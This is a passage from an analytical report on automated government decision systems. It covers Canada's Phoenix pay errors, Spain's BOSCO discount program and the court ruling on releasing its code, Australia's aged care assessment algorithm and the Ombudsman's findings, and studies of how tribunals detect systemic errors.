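The Board reached the opposite result in *St-Onge v. National Research Council of Canada* (2023). Véronique St-Onge was on sick leave after a cancer diagnosis, and her employer kept paying her for eight weeks after her paid leave ran out in 2019. The employer claimed $7,673.95 back in March 2022. The Board applied Ontario's two-year limit, which the province had extended by 183 days during the pandemic, and found the claim too late. It ordered the employer to stop deductions and return what it had taken, according to HR Law Canada.

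The government went to the Federal Court of Appeal, which sent the case back to the Board in December 2024. The parties then withdrew the grievance before the Board decided again, so the question was still open in November 2025. Under a two-year limit, most of the debts from 2016 and 2017 would have expired before the Pay Centre sent its letters.

The six-year limit has not ended collection. The Public Service Alliance of Canada (PSAC), a large federal union, says some departments have sent expired debts to private collectors and to the tax agency, which can take people's tax refunds. In The Canadian Press' *Phoenix pay errors continue to haunt public service a decade after launch* (2026), Karine Chawla, a Transport Canada employee, said she was being told she still owed $35,000 from 2017 onwards. She said most of it was past the six-year limit and that the total included money she had already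 repaid.

PSAC and the government settled damages for the disruption by agreement rather than through a ruling. According to PSAC, members can claim up to $2,500, including those who have retired or left. On Phoenix's ninth anniversary in 2025, the union was still calling for compensation for people with continuing pay problems.

### The backlog and the replacement in 2026

The auditors and the department report different backlogs because the auditors include time and transactions that the department leaves out. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) reports 233,653 overdue transactions on 30 September 2025, two-thirds of them more than a year old. The department's figures from six days earlier show about 186,000. The department does not count the time it spends waiting for documents from other departments, although the employee is still waiting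 for the correct pay.

PSPC says pay was 98.4 per cent accurate at the end of 2025, whereas the auditors report that 29 per cent of employees had an error in their basic or acting pay during 2024–25. These figures also seem to conflict, but they could both be right if the department is counting individual payments. If each of 26 paydays had an independent 1.6 per cent chance of error, about a third of employees would have at least one error in a year. Real errors probably cluster among people whose pay changes often.

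The backlog is shrinking. By the department's count, 92,000 transactions were more than a year old on 25 March 2026, down from 161,000 the previous April. But the department had aimed to have none left by the end of March.

Public Services and Procurement Canada says it uses AI to support pay staff and plans to give it a key role in handling cases. Its monthly figures do not separate AI from other automation. In the month to 25 March 2026, automation processed 25,000 of 104,000 transactions, or 24 per cent, down from 28 per cent in the figures for April 2025. A growing share of automated cases therefore does not explain the shrinking backlog, though AI may have helped staff with the cases they processed manually.

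The government has spent about $5 billion on launching and fixing Phoenix, according to The Canadian Press. The preliminary estimate for its replacement, Dayforce, is more than $4.2 billion, excluding what departments will spend on moving to it. The first three organisations are due to switch in 2027–28, and the government aims to move everyone by March 2031, three years earlier than planned.

The auditors concluded that the government was managing the project in a way that could deliver accurate pay. But they warned that a shorter schedule leaves less time for testing and for clearing old cases, and errors in those cases could carry over into the new system. Simplifying pay rules was a main lesson from Phoenix, but the government had made slow progress on it and was paying for additions to Dayforce to handle the existing rules.

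### Why visible errors took so long to correct

Lafontaine noticed his extra pay in 2016, whereas the job seekers in Australia whose payments stopped unlawfully had no easy way to know that an official should have considered their circumstances. Employees, unions and auditors all identified the problem with Phoenix early, but the delay in review has passed ten years and has no end date because Phoenix still produces errors.

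Phoenix's errors had many causes, and the Canadian government could not switch the system off, because it had to keep paying its employees. The Australian government, by contrast, could stop Robodebt's averaging with one decision and cancel the debts that depended on it. Correcting an old Phoenix error often requires an advisor to reconstruct years of pay, and the Canadian government had cut the number of advisors before it knew whether Phoenix worked.

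An earlier ruling from the Board could have protected employees from unverified claims, but it would not have provided the staff to check their files. The government could write off the oldest disputed overpayments and move the advisors handling them to other work. This would be unfair to people who have already repaid, and it would not help employees like Gervais, who may still be owed wages.

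## Spain: access to the code that decides an electricity discount

The Spanish government uses a program called BOSCO to decide who gets a discount on their electricity bill. In 2019 Civio, a non-profit that monitors public institutions, reported that BOSCO was refusing people who qualified. Civio had already asked for the program's source code. In September 2025, almost seven years after that request, the Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the code.

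### How BOSCO decides

The discount, called the *bono social*, is for "vulnerable consumers". A household qualifies if its income is below a threshold that depends on household size and rises for circumstances such as disability. Some groups qualify at any income, including large families and people on the minimum retirement pension. The Tribunal Supremo (Supreme Court) gives the fullest account in its judgment, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), where it puts the standard discount at 35 per cent of the energy charge.

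Customers apply to their electricity company, which enters their details in BOSCO. The program checks them against official records, including those of the tax and social security authorities. It then reports that the customer meets the requirements, that they do not, or that it could not check. The company must follow the result.

This design protects privacy because the company never sees a customer's tax records. But when BOSCO finds that someone does not meet the requirements, it gives neither the company nor the customer a reason. The customer can complain to the consumer authorities. In November 2024 the Spanish data protection agency concluded that BOSCO makes decisions about people and is not merely a tool for looking up information.

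### A widow below the income threshold

Civio told the courts that BOSCO wrongly refused the discount to widows and asked large families for a consent that the rules did not require. The Supreme Court recorded these claims but did not rule on whether they were correct.

The judgment does not describe the faulty instructions, but an invented example shows how such an error could work. Carmen is a widow who lives alone on 9,000 euros a year, below the 12,000-euro threshold for her household. Her widow's pension does not automatically entitle her to the discount, but she qualifies on income. The program wrongly rejects her because of the type of pension she has.

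| Step | Correct rule | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| Does Carmen's pension qualify her at any income? | No, so check her income | No, so refuse |
| Is her income below 12,000 euros? | Yes, so grant the discount | The program never reaches this step |
| Monthly energy charge of 40 euros | She pays 26 | She pays 40 |

The fault costs Carmen 168 euros a year and affects every widow in her position. A neighbour with the same income from a part-time job would get the discount. Carmen learns only that she does not meet the requirements, so she might reasonably assume her income is too high.

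### What Civio could learn without the code

In September 2018 Civio asked the energy ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, its test results, its source code and any other document explaining how it worked. The ministry did not reply, so Civio complained to the Transparency Council, an independent body that reviews refusals of public information. In February 2019 the council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code, which it considered protected by intellectual property law.

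The ministry handed over a functional analysis, which describes what the program should do, and test cases showing how it should respond to different applicants. According to Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, the organisation revealed errors that same year that were later disputed. Such documents can expose a fault like Carmen's if the designers wrote the wrong rule into the specification, but they cannot show whether the programmers followed it.

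Civio went to court to get the code and lost twice. In December 2021 a judge held that the documents already showed how BOSCO worked and whether it worked correctly, and that Civio's claims of error were therefore unfounded. The judge added that an official body, not the program, made the decision, and that anyone who disagreed could appeal. The Audiencia Nacional, a national court, dismissed Civio's appeal in April 2024.

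Meanwhile the Transparency Council changed its position. It had upheld requests for access to an algorithm as early as 2016, according to a report by Madrid's city government (Ayuntamiento de Madrid, 2025). By 2024 it was again favouring access in other cases, and it chose not to defend its 2019 BOSCO decision before the Supreme Court.

### The state's arguments and the court's answer

The government owned the copyright in BOSCO and argued that releasing the code would let others copy the program. Civio replied that the code was in effect a regulation, which copyright does not cover. The Supreme Court rejected that argument, and Civio conceded at the hearing that copyright applied. But under Spain's transparency law, an agency may withhold information only if doing so is justified and proportionate, and the public interest in access must be weighed. The judges gave the copyright little weight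 because the state had created BOSCO for a public task, not to sell it.

The security argument was stronger. The head of the unit that managed BOSCO reported that an attacker could search the code for unknown weaknesses and use them to reach the connected databases, which held details of people's income, disabilities and experience of gender violence. The National Cryptologic Centre, a government security body, said that releasing any program's source code makes its weaknesses more serious.

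The Supreme Court had to accept the lower courts' finding that a risk existed. But it reasoned that if a risk common to all programs were enough to justify withholding code, no agency would have to release any. The code contained no personal data, and the government had not described the particular danger in enough detail. The court added that outside scrutiny could help find weaknesses early, and noted that Spain had published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app.

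This answers a blanket refusal well, but it leaves open how dangerous releasing BOSCO's code would be. The court suggested ways to reduce the risk of unauthorised copying, such as a signed promise to limit use of the code or a duty of confidentiality, but its order imposes neither. A strict duty of confidentiality would make it hard for other experts to check Civio's findings.

Government lawyers also argued that rejected customers did not need the code to challenge a refusal, because they only had to prove that they met the legal requirements, not that the program had malfunctioned. The argument holds for Carmen if she knows the requirements and complains. But the judges were concerned with errors that a program repeats across many cases without giving reasons. They noted that no independent authority checked that such programs worked correctly, and held that the government's description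 of BOSCO was not enough to verify that it followed the law.

Wisner Glusko, in *The Impact of the Bosco Case*, calls the ruling a turning point. In the SyRI case, a Dutch court had counted secrecy against the state but had not ordered it to release its risk models. The Spanish court went further, although it held only that transparency "may" require access to source code in some cases. It relied on BOSCO's role in granting a social right, the lack of reasons given for its decisions, and the state's ownership of the program. A court could reach a different result for a company's software or for a program that selects people for fraud checks.

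Civio won its case, but it reports that the government had still not delivered the code at the end of 2025. It made enforcing the judgment one of its goals for 2026. Civio had also documented 1,266 cases between 2015 and March 2025 in which Spanish authorities did not comply with transparency rulings.

### Asking for an explanation instead

A person affected by an automated decision can also ask for an explanation, because EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice ruled on this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check.

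The court held that the company must explain clearly which of the customer's data it used and how. Supplying a complex formula would not be enough. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might help. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer can see.

For Carmen, a good explanation would be more useful than the code. If the ministry told her that BOSCO had refused her because of her widow's pension, she could compare that reason with the law. She would have a strong basis for requesting an explanation, because the Spanish data protection agency classed BOSCO's results as automated decisions. But she would depend on the ministry to describe its program correctly, and Britain's benefits department gave a court four different accounts of a much simpler program.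 Civio could not have used the right to an explanation to examine the whole system, because that right belongs to the person whose data the program used.

In France, campaigners combined access to code with a direct legal challenge. The national family benefit agency uses risk scores to choose which recipients to check. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, obtained older versions of the code and found that low income and unemployment raised a person's score. In October 2024, it and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring, arguing that it discriminated and breached data protection law.

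BOSCO's code can be compared with the legal conditions for the discount. A risk score has no equivalent set of conditions, so the French code could show which characteristics counted against people but not, by itself, whether using them was justified. Judging that requires evidence about how well the score identifies errors and whom it burdens.

### How other courts would treat a blocked application

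In *Case 1*, Zußner and Wang (2026) and experts on nine other legal systems considered an invented restaurant owner who applies online for a 5,000-euro pandemic bonus. The website labels her ineligible and blocks her application without giving a reason. An official says the block counts as a formal refusal.

The experts agreed that using an algorithm would not protect the refusal from review. Their answers differ on what a European court would do next:

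| Legal system | Likely approach |
|---|---|
| Austria | The court establishes the facts itself and decides whether she should get the bonus |
| Germany | The agency can supply its missing reasons during the case, and the court awards the bonus if she qualifies |
| France | She can have the refusal annulled because the agency did not tell her that it had used an algorithm |
| Italy | The court can examine the rule, how the program was built and the data it used |
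| United Kingdom | She has strong grounds to argue that the refusal was unreasonable |

A Dutch case shows that even getting to court can be difficult. A man applied online for pandemic support, but the form displayed a message that his housing costs were too low and would not let him finish. The authority argued that his screenshot of the message was not a decision, so he could not challenge it. In 2022 the Amsterdam district court ruled that the screenshot did count as a decision.

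In Austria or Germany the restaurant owner could win without seeing any code, because the court could apply the legal conditions to her circumstances. Carmen could also win this way if a court decided her entitlement afresh, but the court would not need to find out why BOSCO had refused her.

Italian courts look more closely at the cause. In 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, held that judges must be able to check an automated process, from how it was built to the data entered. In a 2024 case about tariffs, a regional court found that a formula had left out part of the legal rule it was supposed to apply. Civio wanted to look for this kind of fault in BOSCO.

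### What the code can prove

The Italian part of the study by Zußner and Wang separates faults in the rule, the program, the data and the hardware. In a fixed-rule system such as BOSCO, source code is strong evidence about faults in the rule and the program. A programmer could follow each instruction, and a lawyer could compare it with the regulations. They could also test a working copy with invented applicants, such as a widow just below the income threshold.

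Other faults leave no trace in the code, as these possible reasons for refusing Carmen show:

| Fault | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The specification excludes widows | The specification and the law |
| The programmer left out the income test | The code and the specification |
| A settings file contains last year's threshold | The settings in use on the day of the decision |
| The tax office has recorded her income twice | The data BOSCO received about her |
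| The connection to the tax office failed | Logs of the program's requests and the replies |
| The ministry installed the wrong version | Installation records |

In Arkansas, for example, reading the correct care formula would not have revealed that a company had installed a faulty version. Reading the instructions reveals even less when the system is a learned model.

The Supreme Court did not specify which version of the code the ministry must deliver. In 2018 Civio asked for the version then in use, but the rules have changed since. For example, people who receive the minimum living income, a benefit Spain introduced in 2020, now qualify for the discount automatically. If the ministry delivers only the current code, Civio can check how BOSCO treats widows today but may not be able to tell why it refused one in 2018.

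Even the right version of the code would not show how many people lost money. To count them, someone would have to search BOSCO's past decisions for widows who were refused the discount and compare their incomes with the threshold. Those records contain personal data, so the court's reasoning about the code would not automatically apply to them. The ministry could do the search itself without giving the records to Civio, but the judgment does not require it to.

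## Australia: an aged care score that assessors cannot change

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set the level of government-funded care that older Australians receive at home. A trained assessor interviews each person and records the answers, but may not change the result, even if it conflicts with their clinical judgment. Officials in the job seeker case, by contrast, had discretion that none of them used. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the government had administered the aged care system unreasonably.

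Assessors use the Integrated Assessment Tool, an application that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing runs. Its results determine what people receive from Support at Home, a home care programme. The department says the tool follows rules and is not artificial intelligence, according to the aged care news site HelloCare (2025).

### From an interview to a funding level

Joan, an invented widow of 84, walks with a frame and cannot shower safely on her own. A neighbour does her shopping and cooks for her most evenings. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom of information law, explains how the system would deal with her:

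1. An assessor asks about Joan's health and daily life and enters the answers in the tool. The assessor may also use some of 11 clinically validated tests, for example of memory or mobility.
2. One algorithm sets her funding level. It considers what she can do for herself, how well her needs are already met, and any "compounding factors" that make her care more complex than that of similar people.
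3. Another algorithm puts her in a priority category, which affects how long she waits.
4. A delegate, who holds the legal power to decide, approves her services and funding level.
5. Joan receives a letter and has 28 days to ask the department to review the decision.

Suppose the tool puts Joan at level 3 of the eight levels for ongoing care. The assessor thinks Joan will soon need level 4 because her neighbour is about to move away. The assessor can write this down, but a Senate inquiry heard that the algorithm does not use written comments (The Medical Republic, *What are human assessors good for*). Neither the assessor nor the delegate can move Joan to level 4.

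The department bases this on section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, which sets the criteria for each level. In the department's view, the section does not let anyone recommend or approve a different level of ongoing care. Assessors may override the tool only to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. The department also told assessors that they could not override the tool for First Nations people, but should consider using culturally appropriate tests.

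If the assessor had forgotten to record that Joan needs help in the shower, somebody could correct the entry. Since June 2026 delegates have been able to return a completed assessment when they find an error. But Joan's answers were accurate, so there is nothing to correct. A reviewer looking at her case afresh would have to apply the same Rules. An assessor who wanted to help her might be tempted to understate what she can do, which would make the department's data less reliable.

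### How assessors lost the override

The government had decided before the 2024–25 budget to remove the override, according to evidence reported by The Medical Republic. In a May 2025 guide, the department still told assessors that they could accept or adjust the tool's results, as HelloCare noted. The department published the manual restricting overrides on 31 October 2025, the day before the new system started. It planned to monitor how often assessors used the override and to take a "supportive and educational approach" with those who used it wrongly.

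Officials had prepared an answer for assessors who asked how anyone would know the algorithm was right without their clinical judgment. The answer was that assessors still used that judgment when they completed the assessment, and that the algorithm drew on data from over 22,000 assessments. Assessors do use judgment in the answers they record, but that does not help an assessor who has recorded everything correctly and disagrees with the result.

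### Complaints and appeals after the rollout

Families, assessors and advocacy groups soon complained. In February 2026 a group of independent and minor-party MPs wrote to the aged care minister, Sam Rae. Their letter, *Implementation of Aged Care Reforms* (2026), described results that were too high as well as too low. In June the government created a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly underrated how urgently they needed help. SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'* (2026) reported on a man who died after being ranked as low priority. One such case cannot show that the ranking was wrong, but it does show that a correction may come too late to help someone near the end of life.

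The first reviews were slow. The Mallee (2026), a regional news site, reported that people made 414 review requests between 1 November 2025 and 23 January 2026, and that the department resolved two of them in that time. In *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, an article on the website Aged Care Guide, Liao later counted 989 requests since November 2025, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old assessment system. SBS News dates the total of 989 to March 2026, which would mean it was reached in about five months.

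By early June the department had finalised 606 of the 989:

| Outcome | Requests | Share of those finalised |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Outcome not given | 65 | 11% |

The four published outcomes cover 541 of the 606 finalised requests, leaving 65 without a published outcome. The department changed the result in 59 per cent of the 224 requests that ended in a decision to change or uphold it.

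That is a high rate, but it is weak evidence of how often the algorithm scores people wrongly. As in Michigan, the people who appeal probably have the stronger cases. Reviewers also have to apply the Rules, so many of the changes may have come from corrected answers rather than disagreement with the algorithm. People may have withdrawn because a new assessment solved their problem or because they gave up. Some of the 102 requests without standing may have come from relatives, since only the older person or a registered supporter can ask for a review.

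Very few people asked for a review. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, and at that pace 989 requests would be roughly one for every hundred people assessed. The department's letters may have made it harder to request one. Its release notes for June 2026 list redesigned decision letters and a "corrected email address" for requesting a review (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026)), so some earlier letters apparently gave the wrong address.

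### What the Ombudsman found

The Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026. At first he was examining complaints about the tool, not the algorithm itself, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). MND Australia, a charity that represents people with motor neurone disease, welcomed the investigation but warned in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that this focus could miss the central problem.

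His report came out on 26 October, just under a year after the rollout. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises its main findings:

- The department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. The Ombudsman was concerned that assessors could not change results they considered clinically inappropriate.
- Public information did not adequately explain how a person's answers produced a result.
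- The department had not met two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations. Under the first, people affected by automated decisions should get a plain explanation and a route to review, and the public should be able to see the rules and algorithms. The second concerned a body to audit such decisions.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman can by law make recommendations about conduct that is unlawful, unreasonable or unjust, so a finding of unreasonableness does not mean that the department broke the law. The Rules prescribe the system's result, whereas the Robodebt method had no proper legal basis, so the critics' label "robo aged care" is an inexact comparison. This difference makes the problem harder to correct in court, because a claimant would probably have to challenge the Rules and not just how the department applied them.

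The criticism about the missing audit body is also a little harsh on the department, because the Royal Commission addressed that recommendation to the whole government.

The Ombudsman said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. The same official acknowledged that the Rules set out only the first two parts of the calculation. The Rules left out the regression equations that estimate how much each compounding factor should add. Both descriptions are fair, because an expert could follow the equations, unlike the inner workings of many learned models, but the department had not put them in the Rules.

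On 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the report appeared, the department published information about the algorithm that sets funding levels. The Ombudsman welcomed this but was not yet sure whether independent specialists could use it to recalculate people's results. If they can, someone like Joan could have her score checked, but this would only show whether the department had followed its own formula.

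The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong one, so its report does not show that the tool underfunds older people in general. *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*, an article on Open Forum, raises that possibility and argues that each of the 11 tests has an error rate and that the errors compound. But it also notes that no studies have examined how well the assessments predict the services people go on to use. In the lawsuits over care formulas in Idaho and Arkansas, by contrast, claimants' lawyers and experts found specific faults in the formulas or the software.

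### The government's case

The department's main argument for the algorithm is consistency. Under the old arrangements, the amount of help a person received could depend on which assessor they saw. The algorithm gives people with the same recorded characteristics the same funding. The department also says that aged care money is limited, so a generous assessor in one region could leave less for people elsewhere. A standard method is a reasonable answer to both problems, and an unrestricted power to override it could bring them back.

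Ministers have also warned about the cost. Rae said an opposition bill to restore the override would cost "in the order of $6 to $11 billion" and make people wait about five months longer for care. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, calls these claims unsubstantiated. They are also hard to reconcile with Rae's statement that the tool fails to capture the needs of only a "small number of people", since correcting a small number of results should not cost billions. The estimate makes sense only if assessors would raise a great many results, either because the tool often sets them too low or because assessors would be too generous. It would take a study of the results to show which explanation is right.

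The department also attributes wrong results to what assessors enter, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. This must be true in some cases, and the correction process introduced in June should help with those, but it leaves out people like Joan, whose answers are right.

The department told the Ombudsman that it had run 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023. It added that it had used the more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25 to change the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

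The department's papers support him. The three-month trial, which began in April 2023, was mainly meant to collect data for building the classification system. The consultancy Taylor Fry then reviewed whether the data were good enough, but did not examine the model that the department built from them. Its opinion mainly concerned a system that would "operate alongside funding assessments rather than determine funding directly", and it thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine funding. The review did not cover whether the system would work well enough to replace a human decision-maker. According to Liao, officials later told a Senate committee that nobody had trialled the final algorithm before the rollout.

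The 2024–25 assessments are better evidence because they are more recent and there are far more of them. But even a large number of assessments can show how the algorithm distributes people between levels without showing whether those levels meet their needs.

### The dispute over human override

The Ombudsman recommended changing the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation rather than accepting it, and pointed to a narrower way of escalating complex cases.

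The opposition's aged care spokeswoman, Senator Anne Ruston, had already introduced a bill to let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's result. The bill would also require decision letters to explain how the tool had been used, and would give people assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment. The Senate passed it in the middle of the year, with only the governing Labor Party voting against it. In August the bill stalled after Labor moved to shut down debate, according to Aged Care Insite.

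Facing defeat in the Senate, Rae had instead promised that a delegate could refer a case to the System Governor, the head of the department, who could then exercise discretion over it. The government expects this review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027.

The new route would be better for Joan than the present rules, but her assessor still could not change the result. The delegate would have to agree that her case was exceptional, and a neighbour moving away might seem too ordinary to qualify. The number of cases could also become a problem, since the department would have 2,000 to decide if delegates referred one in a hundred of 200,000 assessments a year. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps people deal with the aged care system, called the idea "a sensible approach" but said the government still had to clarify how people could appeal.

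The government could let assessors change a result if they gave written reasons, and still keep most of the consistency it wants. The department could check a sample of the changes and look for assessors who overrode the tool unusually often. The overrides would also show which kinds of people the algorithm serves badly, information the department loses by forbidding them.

In late November 2026, a Senate committee's interim report called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm, and linked flawed scores to severe delays in care (Yesil, 2026, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*). A three-month review that the government began in June had left out human oversight (Egan, 2026, *Human oversight not part of IAT review*).

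The government has since announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities. The reviewers are due to report in the first half of 2027, and the government will publish the report and present it to Parliament. The reviewers could find out how often the tool is wrong by asking experienced clinicians to assess a random sample of people without seeing the tool's results, then comparing those results with the clinicians' assessments. If two clinicians assessed each person separately, the reviewers could also see how much human assessors disagree, which is the problem the algorithm was meant to solve.

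## What review caught and what it missed

Tribunals and courts were good at finding faults that one person could prove with their own papers and the text of the law, but much worse at finding faults visible only in the records of thousands of people. No tribunal or court established that a system had selected people unfairly, and only the Idaho court ruled that a formula was too unreliable to use.

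### Six types of error and who found them

Several people often noticed the same fault, and those listed here did most to establish it.

| Type of error | Case | Who found it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule without legal authority | Robodebt | The social security tribunal | One person's debt file and the Act |
| | Arkansas care hours | A state court | A public notice that did not mention the formula |
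| Rule out of step with the law | Australian job seekers | Lawyers advising the department on another issue | The amended Act and the automated process |
| | Dutch childcare debts | The Council of State, after accepting the rule for eight years | Hundreds of appeals and an ombudsman's report |
| | Universal Credit pay dates | The Court of Appeal | Pay dates and assessment periods |
| | BOSCO | Civio, though the Supreme Court did not rule on its claims | The program's specification and test cases |
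| Bad data | Phoenix | Employees, then the Auditor General | Payslips, then pay records for the whole workforce |
| Missing notice | Michigan fraud findings | The federal Department of Labor | How the agency made its findings and told people |
| | Universal Credit rent payments | The High Court | The DWP's accounts of its own procedure |
| Unfair selection | Dutch childcare checks | The Data Protection Authority, after press reports | The tax authority's data and risk model |
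| | British advance payments | The DWP, which found disparities but not proof of discrimination | Its own statistics |
| Inaccurate score | Idaho care budgets | A federal court | The formula, its data and the claimants' experts |
| | Arkansas care software | The claimants' lawyer | Questioning witnesses about particular scores |
| | Australian aged care | Nobody has yet tested how often it is wrong | None |

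Reviewers needed the least evidence to find faults in a rule's legal basis. A tribunal member could see from a single Robodebt file that a yearly total does not prove what someone earned in a fortnight. But legal faults are not always easy for claimants to spot, as the job seeker cancellations showed.

Bodies that could look at many people's records at once uncovered unfair selection. According to Lim (2024), the DWP examined in February 2024 how its model treated different groups, and the public learned of the result through a freedom of information request.

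Accounts of these scandals sometimes merge separate faults. In the Dutch case, the algorithm influenced who was checked, and the all-or-nothing rule created the debts. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of disputes over AI systems, merges the two when it says the algorithm treated dual nationality as a risk and so led to wrongful repayment demands. Removing nationality from the model would have distributed the checks more fairly, but the rule would have been just as harsh for everyone who was checked.

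Some failures can't be traced to a single faulty rule. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) analyses *Holmes v. Knodell*, an American lawsuit over food assistance. Applicants needed an interview but could not get one in time because the phone system was overloaded, and the agency refused them because they had not been interviewed. The paper calls this "emergent arbitrariness" because the unfairness comes from how the whole system performs. A reviewer who opened one file might find only an accurate record that no interview took place. Phoenix had a similar problem, since late forms and a shortage of staff caused many of its errors.

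### What two studies of legal disputes found

In *How Do Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas analysed 71 American court dockets from lawsuits challenging decisions about disability, unemployment and food benefits. Gules-Guctas traced departures from the law to flawed data, problematic design choices and inherent limits of the systems, each of which could introduce errors when a statute was translated into code.

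Michigan's faulty data imports are an example of flawed data, and its averaging of wages was a design choice. A care formula reaches an inherent limit when someone's needs do not fit its categories. This classification works less well for Universal Credit pay dates, because the software followed regulations that were themselves the problem.

*Naming And Blaming Automated Decision-Making Systems*, a 2023 dissertation by Gules-Guctas, used interviews, expert reports and witness testimony to study how people turn errors in automated decisions into lawsuits. It found that the lawsuits revealed types of error that formal audits miss. But before suing, claimants struggled to work out what had gone wrong. Agencies had not explained the decisions, and questioning the software in administrative hearings was futile. Success depended heavily on whether claimants could argue that the state had denied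 them due process.

Stewart's study of 168 disputes also covers private decisions, including hiring, housing and credit. Stewart searched two legal databases, reviewed about 800 results, and added regulators' cases and others found through academic surveys, journalists and campaign groups. A dispute qualified if an algorithm had played a material part in a harmful decision and somebody had challenged it formally. Stewart then coded how much evidence the challengers obtained:

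- **Full access:** the input data, the results, and either the system's logic or comparable cases.
- **Partial access:** the results or patterns in aggregate data, but not the inputs or logic.
- **No access:** the system remained opaque throughout.

Success meant a court ruling for the challenger, a regulator's finding against the defendant, or a settlement of at least $50,000. Challengers nearly always succeeded if they had some access and nearly always failed if they had none. Among the resolved cases that Stewart classes as government benefits, challengers with access won all 20, and those without won one of three. Four challengers received detailed explanations but no access, and all four lost.

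The coding may exaggerate the link between access and success. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers made specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims were general. People who can make specific claims probably have better cases, so this rule would connect access with success even if access made no difference. Stewart coded every case alone, although a second coding of 50 cases matched the first on access in 47.

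Some entries are also doubtful. Stewart lists SyRI as a case with full access, but the Dutch government never showed the court its risk models, and this secrecy was one of the main reasons it lost. Reclassifying the case would raise the success rate for cases without access from one in 11 to two in 12. Stewart also describes disputes with Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn as lost despite access, but the paper's case list records no access in any of them. Stewart argues that people should be able to test a decision before they contest it, whatever the effect on results, and does not claim that access causes success.

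Stewart proposes a right to test a system without seeing its code. After an adverse decision, a person could submit up to 50 altered versions of their own case to see whether the result changed. A widow whom BOSCO had refused could change only her pension type, and if the refusal became an approval, she would have found the fault. But such tests would not have shown a job seeker that the law now required an official's judgment. For fraud detection, Stewart would allow tests only through intermediaries, such as licensed representatives, so that people could not learn how to avoid detection.

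Neither study can show how often automated decisions are wrong, because both include only disputed decisions. *Complexity, errors, and administrative burdens* instead uses data from American unemployment insurance, and found that automation improved accuracy in simpler programmes but could increase errors in more complex ones. A collection of lawsuits would not show the improvement, since people rarely sue over correct decisions.

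### What a tribunal sees

Suppose two agencies each make 100,000 automated decisions. Agency A sends confusing letters, and only 2 per cent of the people it treats wrongly appeal. Agency B makes fewer mistakes and explains its decisions clearly, so 20 per cent of the people it treats wrongly appeal. At both agencies, half of these appeals are settled or withdrawn.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
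| Wrong decisions | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeals against them | 200 | 200 |
| Settled or withdrawn | 100 | 100 |
| Decided by the tribunal | 100 | 100 |
| Share of wrong decisions the tribunal sees | 1% | 10% |

Agency A makes ten times as many errors as the other agency, but the tribunal sees 100 from each. Suppose it also decides 100 appeals per agency against decisions that were correct. It will overturn half of the decisions it reviews from each agency, although their true error rates are 10 per cent and 1 per cent. If 20 tribunal members share the work equally, each will see five of Agency A's errors and could easily take them for isolated mistakes.

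Settlements can hide a systemic error from a tribunal, because the agency can choose which cases to settle. If 40 of the 200 appeals against Agency A concern the same software fault, the agency can settle those 40 first and the tribunal will never hear about the fault. Australian officials recalculated Madeleine Masterton's debt five days after she sued, and Dutch judges helped arrange settlements that left the childcare rule in place.

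Robodebt claimants reached the tribunal even less often than the people in this example. Terry Carney, who ruled against the scheme as a tribunal member in 2017, calculates in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) that about one in 2,000 of the scheme's debts got there. He bases this on 794,000 debts owed by 526,000 people, more than the 433,000 people in the 2026 settlement judgment. If the tribunal decided the 545 cases that the Royal Commission identified, the share would be nearer one in 1,500.

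The department had not labelled its Robodebt cases, so to produce even these figures, staff had to search debt files by hand for suspiciously steady fortnightly incomes. They could not do this for internal reviews, so nobody knows how many people lost at that stage and gave up.

Michigan offers a rare comparison between computer-made fraud findings that were appealed and those that were not. Of the appealed findings, 92 per cent did not survive, and the state later reversed 85 per cent of the rest. The appeals had therefore given a fairly accurate picture, but this became clear only after the state re-examined the cases that nobody had appealed.

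### Errors that produce no complaint

People seldom appeal against a mistake in their favour. An older person whose aged care score is too high receives more help and has no reason to object. Someone whose benefit is too large may not realise it until a debt letter arrives years later. Agencies have a financial reason to look for overpayments themselves, so they are more likely to find these errors than to find people they have wrongly refused.

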